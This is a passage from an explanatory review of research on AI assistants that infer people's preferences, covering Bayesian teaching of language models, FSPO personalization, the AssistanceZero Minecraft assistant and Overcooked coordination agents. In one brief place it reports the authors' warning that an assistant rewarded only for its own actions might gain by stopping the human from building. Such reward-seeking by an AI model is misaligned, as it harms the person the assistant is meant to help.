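Qiu and colleagues then trained the three small models on ten conversations with each of the 624 users. In one version of the data, the assistant always recommends the flight the user wants. In the other, it recommends whatever the exact Bayesian assistant would. In the second round of the example, the answer-trained model would learn to recommend D and the Bayes-trained model would learn to recommend E.

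The table gives percent accuracy after five rounds on flights and on two tasks the models were not trained on, hotels and shopping. The reference score for flights and hotels comes from exact Bayesian inference, and the one for shopping comes from a model trained directly on that task.

| Task | Model | No further training | Answer-trained | Bayes-trained | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma | 37 | 61 | 76 | 81 |
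| Flights | Llama | 38 | 62 | 75 | 81 |
| Flights | Qwen | 37 | 53 | 68 | 81 |
| Hotels | Gemma | 37 | 53 | 66 | 81 |
| Hotels | Llama | 41 | 56 | 65 | 81 |
| Hotels | Qwen | 36 | 48 | 59 | 81 |
| Shopping | Gemma | 54 | 61 | 73 | 84 |
| Shopping | Llama | 59 | 63 | 70 | 82 |
| Shopping | Qwen | 43 | 66 | 69 | 81 |

Training on the Bayesian teacher's answers works better than training on the true answers, even though the teacher is often wrong. In theory, the true answers should be sufficient, because the exact Bayesian probabilities minimize the log loss on them, but they are a noisy target. Among users with the same history as in the example, the true answer is E two-thirds of the time and D otherwise, and the model has to infer these proportions from conversations that are nearly all different. For the same users, the Bayesian teacher's answer is always E. The noise probably explains part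 of the difference, but if it were the only problem, more training conversations should help, and Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement from adding them.

They also tested whether wrong answers of any kind would help, perhaps by preventing the model from memorising. Gemma scored only 45% after learning from a teacher that gave a random wrong answer 40% of the time, about as often as the Bayesian assistant errs.

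Another control varied the teacher's prior. With a uniform prior, which matches the simulated users, the student scored the 76% shown in the table. It scored 71% with a prior taken from Gemma's stated expectations about travellers, and 66% with a prior opposed to those expectations. Some of the teacher's wrong assumptions therefore carried over to the student, as the fitted-prior hypothesis predicts, although even the worst student beat the answer-trained model. The two biased teachers' own scores would be the mismatched Bayesian baseline here, and comparing each student with its teacher would show whether the student copied the prior or partly corrected it.

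The flight scores come from new sets of flights, but all 624 reward functions occur in the training data, so the scores are not evidence of transfer to new users.

### More features, hotels and a web shop

The mildest transfer test changed the number of features from four to between two and eight, and added new ones such as the number of checked bags. This changes both the environment and the reward functions. The number of possible users grows exponentially with the number of features, so even exact inference becomes less accurate. The trained models still scored well above the untrained ones, and their scores fell only moderately relative to exact inference.

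The hotel task changes the environment from flights to hotels, which differ in distance from the centre, price, rating and amenities. The users again have four weights with the same five possible values and always choose the best option. Numerically, the two tasks are nearly the same, and exact inference scores 81% on both, but the Bayes-trained models scored 9 or 10 points lower on hotels than on flights. They had therefore learned something more general than how to book flights, but part of it depended on the flight setting.

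The web shop is a larger change because the options and the form of the reward function are both new. It uses descriptions of real products, and each user has a few goals, such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. A text-matching rule scores how well each product meets these goals. The space of possible goals is too large for exact inference. Training on flights gave the models about half to two thirds of the improvement they could get from training directly on shopping. Bayesian teaching clearly outperformed training on true answers for Gemma and Llama, but for Qwen the three-point difference was not statistically significant.

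In all three tests, the user still picks the option with the highest reward every time. The behaviour model therefore stays the same.

### Users who are people

Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people as users. Each person first rated how much they cared about the four flight features, then chose a flight in each of five rounds. Both kinds of trained model improved over the rounds, and the Bayes-trained ones were consistently better. But the trained models and the exact Bayesian assistant all did much worse with these people than with simulated users.

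People chose the flight that their own ratings predicted only 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Some of the disagreement is presumably due to carelessness. Some may arise because the weighted sum cannot describe a person who ignores price below $400, or one who likes to leave at noon, since the weight on departure time can only favour the earliest or the latest flights. Bayes-trained Gemma's advantage over the original model was larger among people whose choices matched their ratings in at least four rounds, who accounted for about 40% of the data.

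The Bayes-trained models also did better with people than the exact Bayesian assistant they were trained on. Gemma came within five points of exact inference on users from its training generator and beat the mismatched Bayesian baseline on users from outside it, so it formally meets both conditions for a transferable skill.

However, this baseline is unusually easy to beat. The exact assistant assumes that users never make mistakes, so a single inconsistent choice permanently rules out the user's true preferences. If users make mistakes 10% of the time, this happens in 41% of five-round conversations. Bayes-trained Gemma also beat the exact assistant in a test with simulated users who made random errors, when the error rate was between 10% and 60%. The network may have done better only because its imprecise updates never rule anything out completely. Exact inference that allowed for occasional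 mistakes would be a fairer comparison, and beating it would be much stronger evidence of skill.

### Looking for beliefs inside the models

Accuracy scores cannot show whether a model estimates a user's preferences. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined the trained models' internal states, mainly in Gemma.

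The Bayes-trained model recommended the same flight as the exact Bayesian assistant in 84% of cases and the answer-trained model did so in 69%, while the original model was close to the 33% expected by chance. The Bayes-trained model also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to the assistant's last choice. When the answer-trained model disagreed, it gave them 48% and 26%.

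Replacing one of the user's choices with a random one did not significantly change agreement with the exact assistant. With three random choices, agreement fell significantly, to about 77% for the Bayes-trained model and 59% for the answer-trained one, according to Tsvilodub and colleagues' regression. High agreement is not necessarily desirable in this case, because the exact assistant picks the user's preferred flight only 42% of the time with three random choices.

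The researchers looked for beliefs using linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. They fitted the probes to predict the exact assistant's probability for each of the five possible weights on each feature. In the original model, the probes performed about the same as a uniform guess. In both trained models, the probes could read the beliefs in the middle layers, roughly 15 to 25 of 42. Their error, measured as KL divergence, was about 0.25 in the Bayes-trained model and 0.40 in the answer-trained one, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for a uniform guess, depending on the feature.

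A network can contain information that it never uses, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also changed the beliefs. For example, they averaged the internal states from 500 conversations in which the user clearly liked long flights, then blended this average into the model's state during another conversation. They checked whether the model's recommendation changed when the exact assistant's would. Their score gives equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not, so a model that never changes its answer gets 0.5.

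The Bayes-trained model scored 0.77 and the answer-trained model 0.52. When the researchers put the Bayes-trained model's beliefs into the answer-trained model, its score rose to 0.61, and the reverse swap lowered the Bayes-trained model's score to 0.61. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Better beliefs therefore account for part of the difference between the models, but the Bayes-trained model also makes better use of its beliefs.

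A further test supports this. The researchers fed the decoded beliefs into an exact program that calculated the best flight. With the Bayes-trained model's beliefs, the program's choice matched the ideal assistant's 86% of the time, only two points more than the model's own choice did. With the answer-trained model's beliefs, it matched 78% of the time, nine points more than the model's own choice. Answer training had apparently given the model more information about users than it used in its recommendations.

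Changing the beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. Qiu and colleagues had earlier asked the models to rate the user's preferences, then calculated recommendations from those ratings. Bayesian teaching raised the accuracy of these recommendations from 48% to 72% for Gemma, but only from 34% to 36% for Qwen, even though Qwen's direct recommendations had improved by 31 points. A model can therefore learn to make good recommendations without being able to rate the user's preferences accurately.

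This internal evidence counts against a shortcut. A model that only matched surface patterns in the flights would not need an estimate of the user's weights that changes its recommendation in the right direction. But the evidence does not help to decide between a skill and a fitted prior, since exact inference under the generator's assumptions would also need such an estimate. Tsvilodub and colleagues studied only the flight task and say it is open whether their findings extend to less structured tasks. Researchers could next apply the flight probes to hotel conversations. If the probes could detect a user's attitude to price there, the two tasks would share an internal representation, which would help to explain the transfer.

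### A reward function for each synthetic user

A flight has a handful of features, but an answer to an open-ended question can be good or bad in many ways. Companies usually train language models on preferences pooled from many people, which can erase the differences between those people. If half of the raters want short film reviews and half want long ones, a single reward function may give length no weight.

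*FSPO* (few-shot preference optimisation; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) treats each user as a separate task, with that user's reward function to infer. The model's prompt contains a few of the user's earlier choices between pairs of answers, followed by a new question. During training, the model also gets the user's choice between two answers to that question. After training, its weights stay fixed, and it adapts to a new person only through the examples in the prompt, as in context-based meta-IRL.

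The usual behaviour model for such choices is the noisy planner with only two options. FSPO does not train a separate network to compute the reward. It uses the change in an answer's log probability relative to a reference model, π_ref, as the reward. In the version of the loss that Singh and colleagues write out, training compares this change for the preferred answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$:

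$$h=\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad \text{loss}=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

Here x is the whole prompt, including the user's earlier choices, and β controls how far the model may move from the reference (it is not the reliability of a planner). If β is 0.1, the target for h is 5, so training pushes the model to multiply the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by about 150. The fixed target stops the model from increasing those odds without limit.

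Four binary choices can distinguish at most 16 kinds of user, and fewer if some of the answers are predictable. Singh and colleagues therefore add an optional step in which the model first describes the user, for example as "family-oriented", and then uses that description to answer. They train this step by favouring descriptions that are closer to the true one. Like the labelled rewards of Schwarzer and colleagues, true descriptions are easy to get for synthetic users but not for real people.

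Language models generated more than a million preferences for the training data. Singh and colleagues found two properties of this data crucial for transfer to real users:

- **Variety.** Sampling several answers to the same question from a language model tends to produce similar ones. The researchers instead had a model list different viewpoints on the question first and then write an answer from each. A choice between answers that really differ reveals more about the user.
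- **Consistency.** Some invented users had descriptions too vague to determine which answer they would prefer. The researchers had a model add detail to each such description until it led to a clear choice, so that one user's choices would fit together.

The researchers tested FSPO on up to 1,500 synthetic users in three domains: reviews in a user's preferred style, explanations for a given level of education, and general questions from users with varied descriptions. In an automatic comparison, its answers beat those of an unpersonalised model 87% of the time on average. In a controlled study with real people asking open-ended questions, FSPO won 70% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

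The human result matters more, because it shows that training on invented people can make answers better for real ones. The 17-point difference does not directly measure the loss in transfer, since the judges differed as well as the users. But some loss is likely, because the consistency requirement makes the synthetic users easier to learn from by removing those who have no settled preference or who contradict themselves. People in the flight study contradicted their stated preferences in 40% of their choices.

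According to Singh and colleagues, earlier work on individual reward functions was tested less broadly. One method from 2024 learned a distribution of rewards but was tried on only a few artificial users, such as one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. Another predicted answers to multiple-choice surveys, so it is unclear whether it would help a model tailor its writing to a user.

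### How much comes from human text

The flight study gives an unusually direct measure of a pretrained model's prior about people, before it has any information about an individual. The original Gemma scored 37% when all 624 simulated users were equally common. When Qiu and colleagues kept only the users whose preferences matched those stated by real people, it scored about 60%. Only the users changed, so they account for the difference. Most people want cheap flights, and a model that favors cheap flights by default will often be right without inferring anything about the individual.

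With the human participants, the original models did well at first but did not improve over the rounds. When Qiu and colleagues tested Gemma on new flights using people's stated preferences, the original model started out best but got worse as it saw more choices. The Bayes-trained model started lower but finished highest. A single score after one round could therefore have been misleading about which model was better at learning about users.

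Training on uniformly distributed users also seems to have replaced some of this knowledge. The original Gemma lost about ten points of accuracy for each unit of distance between a user's weights and the model's own prior. After Bayesian teaching, that relationship almost disappeared. This helps with users who like long, expensive flights, but real travellers rarely do. A designer could try to keep both benefits by training on synthetic users whose preferences are distributed like those of real people, or by giving the Bayesian teacher a prior estimated from people.

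Prior knowledge of people's tastes cannot explain the hotel result, because the simulated hotel users were again uniformly distributed and the original models were close to chance on that task. What a model learns after pretraining clearly matters, since Bayesian teaching worked better than training on true answers even though both versions started from the same model. Sarangi and Salam also started from a pretrained model, but their training on stories about beliefs hardly transferred.

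But pretraining probably also contributes to the transfer. A network trained from random weights on flight conversations would not have learned what "free breakfast" means, or that three stars are better than two. The language model learned this in pretraining, so the flight task only has to teach it how to use a person's choices. That task may have taught a general method of updating that works wherever the model can interpret the options.

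The model that adapts to users in FSPO was trained on human text, and so were the models that generated those users and selected their preferred answers. The generator is therefore not independent of people in the way that a grid world is. Its prior over users comes from how a language model describes differences between people, which may be fairly accurate for common types and much less accurate for people who rarely write about themselves. The 70% win rate is against an unpersonalised model. Comparing FSPO with the same pretrained model, given the same examples but no FSPO training, would show how much the meta-learning added.

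One could test the role of text in the flight models by keeping the hotels' numbers but replacing their features with invented ones, such as a "dorn" of 0.3 and a "velt" of 0.8, so that no text describes the features or people's tastes for them. If a Bayes-trained model still improved over five rounds, it would have learned to update from choices without relying on what the features mean. If it performed only at chance, the transfer to real hotels would have depended on familiar words.

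## Trials with human partners

People in the flight study only had to choose between options. When a person and an assistant work in the same place, the assistant has to act before it is sure of the person's goal, and the person may respond by changing what they do. Trials in this setting test whether an assistant trained with simulated people is useful to real people, but a good result doesn't always mean the assistant has inferred what its partner wants.

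### A reward that only one player knows

An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who share one reward function. The reward depends on a goal θ that the human knows and the assistant does not. The assistant sees the history of states and actions, and both players' policies are scored by the total discounted reward

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big],$$

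where $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are the actions of the human and the assistant at step t. The assistant earns nothing from a correct prediction of θ unless it acts on it.

If the human's policy is fixed, finding the best assistant becomes a single-agent planning problem with a hidden variable. Designers must therefore again choose a model of how people act, and the trained assistant depends on that choice.

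Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, report that earlier assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. They built a much larger one in a version of the game Minecraft, where the goal is a house. The world is a grid of 11×10×10 positions, each holding one of ten block types (one of them is air). Both players can move, place blocks and break blocks, but only the human can see the plan of the house. An action earns 1 if it brings the grid one step closer to the plan and −1 if it takes it one step further away. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign from this description.)

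The houses come from CraftAssist, a dataset of houses that people built when asked to build whatever they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of them to fit and set some aside for testing. Their figure of more than 10^400 possible goals counts arrangements of blocks, most of which don't look like a house. The variety in the dataset is much smaller, and it is this variety that matters for inference. The dataset still has the advantage that its prior over goals reflects what people built rather than what a programmer imagined.

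### Predicting the house and planning with the prediction

Standard reinforcement learning did badly here because most blocks the assistant places early in training are wrong, so it learns to place almost none. Laidlaw and colleagues improved the results somewhat by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the human from building.

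Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on it. It extends AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network in AssistanceZero reads the history and has four outputs:

- a probability for each action the assistant could take
- an estimate of the total future reward
- a probability for each block type at each position in the finished house
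- a probability for each action the human might take next

The third output performs amortised inference of the goal. Training uses log loss against the true plans, so an ideal network would output the posterior under the training houses and the simulated human. The reward is a sum over positions, so the probabilities for separate positions are enough to calculate an action's expected reward.

The search simulates sequences of actions. At each step it picks a promising action for the assistant, samples a human action from the fourth output, and estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses. If the network gives a 70% probability that a block belongs in a certain place, placing it there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. At 40% the expected reward is −0.2, so the assistant should do something else. The network also updates its prediction of the house after each simulated human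 action, so the search can take into account that waiting may reveal more about the plan.

After training, the assistant did as well with the network's first output alone as it did with the search, so the network had also learned the results of planning.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tested the assistants with two simulated humans on houses not used in training. One simulated human imitates recorded players, and the other combines imitation with search. The table compares AssistanceZero with the best version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and with two assistants that learned by imitation. The pretrained assistant learned from 10,000 games to predict a simulated human's next action without seeing the plan. The fine-tuned assistant is the pretrained one after further training on recordings of an expert human assistant.

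| Simulated human | Assistant | House completed (%) | Blocks placed or broken by the human | House built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| Imitation | PPO | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8 | 158 | 27.0 |
| Imitation and search | None | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Imitation and search | Pretrained | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| Imitation and search | Fine-tuned | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
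| Imitation and search | AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

AssistanceZero saved the second simulated human about 27% of its work. The comparison with the fine-tuned assistant is less informative than the gap suggests, because that assistant had only nine games with the expert to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings to get the most from those games, but more recordings might have helped more.

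### Which simulated human to train with

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight simulated humans, some based only on reward and some on 18 recorded games by five people. They measured how well each one predicted real players' actions, using cross-entropy (lower is better), and how fast it built alone.

| Simulated human | Cross-entropy | House completed after 10 minutes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy planner (PPO) | 12.23 | 99 |
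| Planner with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100 |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41 |
| Imitation and search | 1.98 | 75 |
| People | – | 80 |

The PPO model approximates the noisy planner that most IRL methods assume. If the reported logarithms are natural, the PPO model gave a typical human action a probability of about 1 in 200,000, while the combined model gave it about 1 in 7. The pure imitation model predicted single actions slightly better than the combined model but built far too slowly, apparently because small errors accumulated.

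Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight behaviour models and tested it with all the others. Few of the earlier studies attempted this kind of cross-generator test, in which only the behaviour model changes. Most assistants helped most simulated humans somewhat. Those trained with the two planners did worst overall, and those trained with a combination of imitation and search did best. Exact inference isn't feasible with this many houses, so we can't tell whether the assistants did better or worse than the mismatched Bayesian baseline. But the result fits the theory that an assistant trained with unrealistically competent people misreads less competent ones.

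### Sixteen people and their houses

For the human trial, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the combined model. Sixteen participants each received a different house from the test set and built it five times: first for practice, then once alone, once with the fine-tuned assistant, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human player. The order of the last four builds varied between participants to balance the effect of learning the house. Participants did not know which assistant they had.

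Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The 90% confidence intervals were 0.3 to 0.5 points either way, so the lead over the fine-tuned assistant is clear even in such a small trial. Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when working alone. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. For example, if it built a wall too high and the person broke one block, it removed the rest of the extra row.

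The goals in this trial were houses that the assistant had not seen, drawn from the same dataset as the training houses. The difference from training was that the assistant worked with real people instead of a simulated human. The simulated human was fitted to recordings of other people doing the same task with the same kind of plan, so the difference in behaviour was probably smaller than it would be for an assistant in someone's home. The participants were also following a plan that the researchers gave them, so they had no reason to change their minds halfway, which people who build for themselves often do.

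### Varying the partners

Another line of research trains assistants with populations of artificial partners. Its standard test is a cooking game called Overcooked, in which two players share a small kitchen and get the same reward for each soup they deliver. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the test to show a weakness of self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. These agents did very well together but far worse with a simulated human. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for instance, two copies may learn to always walk clockwise, and then block anyone who goes the other way.

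Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) argued in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* that the key is to train with diverse partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), first trains 32 agents by self-play from different random starting points, so that they settle on different habits. It keeps an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. A new agent then learns to work with all 96 versions. Their weights stay fixed, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

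The trial had 114 participants, who each played 20 one-minute games with different agents across five kitchens. Teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a population that learned together, or with an imitation model of people. Participants also preferred the FCP agent to each of the others, although the preference over the agent trained with the imitation model was only just significant (p = 0.047).

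Variety in the training partners' skill made a large difference. With a simulated human, the FCP agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if the agent had trained with just the fully trained partners. With an untrained partner, the scores were 8.6 and 1.0. The number of partners mattered less. Increasing the starting points from 4 to 32 raised the score with the simulated human from 8.4 to 10.6, and increasing them to 128 raised it only to 10.8.

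This seems to conflict with the Minecraft study, where simulated humans fitted to real data gave the best assistants. But Strouse and colleagues modeled people with pure imitation, which also reproduced human building speed poorly in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues did not try a population with varied skill, and a mixture of weak and strong planners might have done much better in Minecraft than a single strong one.

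### Varying the kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) took almost the opposite approach in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their method, cross-environment cooperation (CEC), has an agent practise only with itself, but in a different kitchen each time. A program that can produce about 10^17 kitchens takes the walls of one of five standard kitchens, places the pots, ingredients, plates and serving points at random, and checks that the players can still make soup.

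The reasoning is that a habit such as "walk clockwise" or "use the left pot" stops working when the kitchen keeps changing, so the agent has to learn what the task requires. In a toy version, two agents had to enter different target squares. CEC agents that had never been paired before scored 0.931 on a grid they had not trained on, where perfect coordination would have scored 0.955. Agents trained by self-play on that same grid often failed to coordinate when paired with each other, because some had learned to go up and others to go down.

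The human trial had 80 participants, 40 in each of two difficult kitchens. CEC had not trained in either kitchen, while the main methods it was compared with had. It still scored significantly higher with people than FCP did. It scored lower than E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict the partner's actions. However, participants rated CEC as more adaptive and less frustrating than E3T, and it collided with them less often. A version of CEC with some extra training in the test kitchen was rated significantly better than both E3T and FCP.

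FCP and E3T scored zero with artificial partners in 100 new kitchens. Each agent had trained in a single kitchen, so these scores aren't evidence against training with varied partners in itself. Jha and colleagues tried to combine varied partners with varied kitchens by training E3T across many kitchens. In the five standard kitchens, the combination scored 28 and CEC alone scored 131. They suspect that the combined task needs a larger network and longer training.

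Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, later made the combination work. They trained several CEC agents, kept early, middle and late versions of each, as FCP does, and trained a new agent with them across many kitchens. They also trained the new agent to predict the game's next state, which depends partly on its partner's actions. In a trial with 73 participants in the same two kitchens, this agent scored significantly higher than CEC, FCP and three other methods. The comparison did not include E3T, which had outperformed CEC with human partners.

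A simpler task in the same study helps explain why CEC alone was not enough. Two agents had to go to the same one of two places and stay there. CEC coped with new places but did much worse with unfamiliar partners, and when both were new it scored about half as much as the combined method. Even an agent trained in many environments can therefore settle on a tie-breaking habit that unfamiliar partners don't share. The two claims are compatible because varied environments remove habits tied to one layout, while an agent needs varied partners to lose habits that work in any layout as long as its partner is a copy of itself.

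More variety among partners isn't always better. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each population differed in their choice of actions. Their own population scored 0.30, close to FCP's 0.31 and well below the 0.43 of CoMeDi, a method designed to produce diverse partners. Their agent still did better with people than CoMeDi's.

### Cooperation without goal inference

These trials differ in what the assistant had to find out.

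| Trial | Participants | Varied in training | Test setting | Goal hidden from the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Partners | Kitchens used in training | No |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | Kitchens | Kitchens new to CEC | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | Both | Kitchens new to CEC and the combined method | No |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | 16 | Houses | New houses from the same dataset | Yes |

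In Overcooked, all players are supposed to want soup, so an agent can do well without inferring a partner's goal. Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their agents adapt to people within one task and are not designed to infer preferences in general. An agent will score higher with almost any partner if it keeps out of the way, uses whichever pot is free and does whatever job is left. Jha and colleagues think avoiding collisions is a general norm of this sort.

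*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example where such habits fail. In one kitchen, onion soup is the efficient choice and tomato soup takes many extra steps. FCP varies the behaviour model but gives every agent the same reward function, so all the partners in its population learn to make onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup, the FCP agent ruins it. The paper proposes training with partners who have different preferences, even when those preferences lower the official score.

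Even adaptation to a partner's role can be shallow. *PopGen* (2026) tested agents with artificial partners that did only some of the jobs. When the partner only plated and served soup, the self-play agent put no ingredients in the pot, and an FCP agent also kept to plating and did little. An agent trained on the paper's more varied population added about five onions per game. This is a real gain, but an agent that had simply learned to fill any empty pot it saw would do the same without modelling its partner.

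To get a better view of what their agent represents, Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read from its memory whether its partner was an early, middle or late version. The classifier's accuracy was above chance and rose during the game, while the same method found no such information in CEC. With human partners, the classifier's output was loosely related to their self-reported experience. The agent also used this information. When one pot needed one more onion and another needed two, it took its onion to the fuller pot if the partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup got made. With a skilled partner, it used the nearer pot and relied on the partner to add the last onion.

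This goes beyond robust habits, because the agent infers its partner's skill. Zhang and colleagues write that its memory represents a broad level of skill and not a particular partner's intentions. All the partners had the same reward, so nothing in training encouraged the agent to represent different goals.

The Minecraft assistant had a reason to infer its partner's goal, and its results are better evidence that it did so. Some of its help could still come from the prior alone. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations takes a lot. Without memory, the assistant built none of the house, compared with 25% in the matching run with memory. But a network without memory can still see much of the evidence about the goal, because the grid shows each block and who last changed it. The assistant without memory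 may therefore have failed for some reason other than being unable to watch the person over time, such as difficulty in training. Jha and colleagues found that CEC agents without memory could not learn the toy task even with themselves as partners.

A more direct control would give the assistant the goal predictions from a different person's game, as Rabinowitz and colleagues did when they gave ToMnet another agent's character embedding. The help that remained would show how much it can do without knowing this person's goal. The corrections suggest that the assistant would help considerably less, since the height of a wall is specific to one house.

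### When people adapt to the assistant

The score in a human trial measures the team's performance, and people are good at working around a partner's faults. Suppose an agent always walks clockwise round a ring-shaped kitchen, half of its partners start in the other direction, and a perfect game produces ten soups. A simulated partner that never turns round would block the agent for the whole game, so the average would be five soups. A person who found the way blocked would turn round and lose perhaps one soup, so the average would be 9.5. An agent that noticed the problem and turned round itself would also average 9.5. The human trial would give the two agents the same score, although the one that always walks clockwise has no model of its partner.

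Something like this happened in the FCP trial. One participant wrote that some partners chose a job and stuck to it, and that taking the other job seemed the most efficient way to work. Jha and colleagues warn that an agent that earns a high reward may be forcing people to adapt to it or doing the work alone. Conversely, they suggest that CEC may have lost points by going along with participants who played badly, which would help explain why it scored lower than E3T but got better ratings.

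Researchers have tried several ways to make the difference visible. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which includes a trial with 40 people, reports collisions per delivery and participants' judgements of how fluent the teamwork was. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) uses only kitchens where players can't score highly by working separately. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) extends each game to four minutes, partly to better compare how agents adapt during a game. None of these measures directly shows which of the two players adapted. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) avoids the problem by using simulated humans, but its result then depends on another behaviour model.

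The Minecraft trial has the same weakness. During training, the simulated human plans as if the assistant will do nothing, so it never tries to teach the assistant. Real participants may have learned within a few minutes that breaking one wrong block makes the assistant fix the others, and then done it on purpose. Varying the order of the assistants balances what people learn about the house, but not what they learn about the assistant during a game. Such teaching is welcome in practice, but it makes the assistant's inference look better than it would be with someone who ignored the assistant.

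The trial's design offers a way to separate the two. Every participant also built the house alone, with no assistant to adapt to. Researchers could feed recordings of those solo games to the network, score its predictions of the finished house at each step, and do the same for the assisted games. The solo scores would measure how well the network infers a goal from ordinary human behaviour. Any improvement in the assisted games, at the same stage of building, would suggest how much people were helping it.
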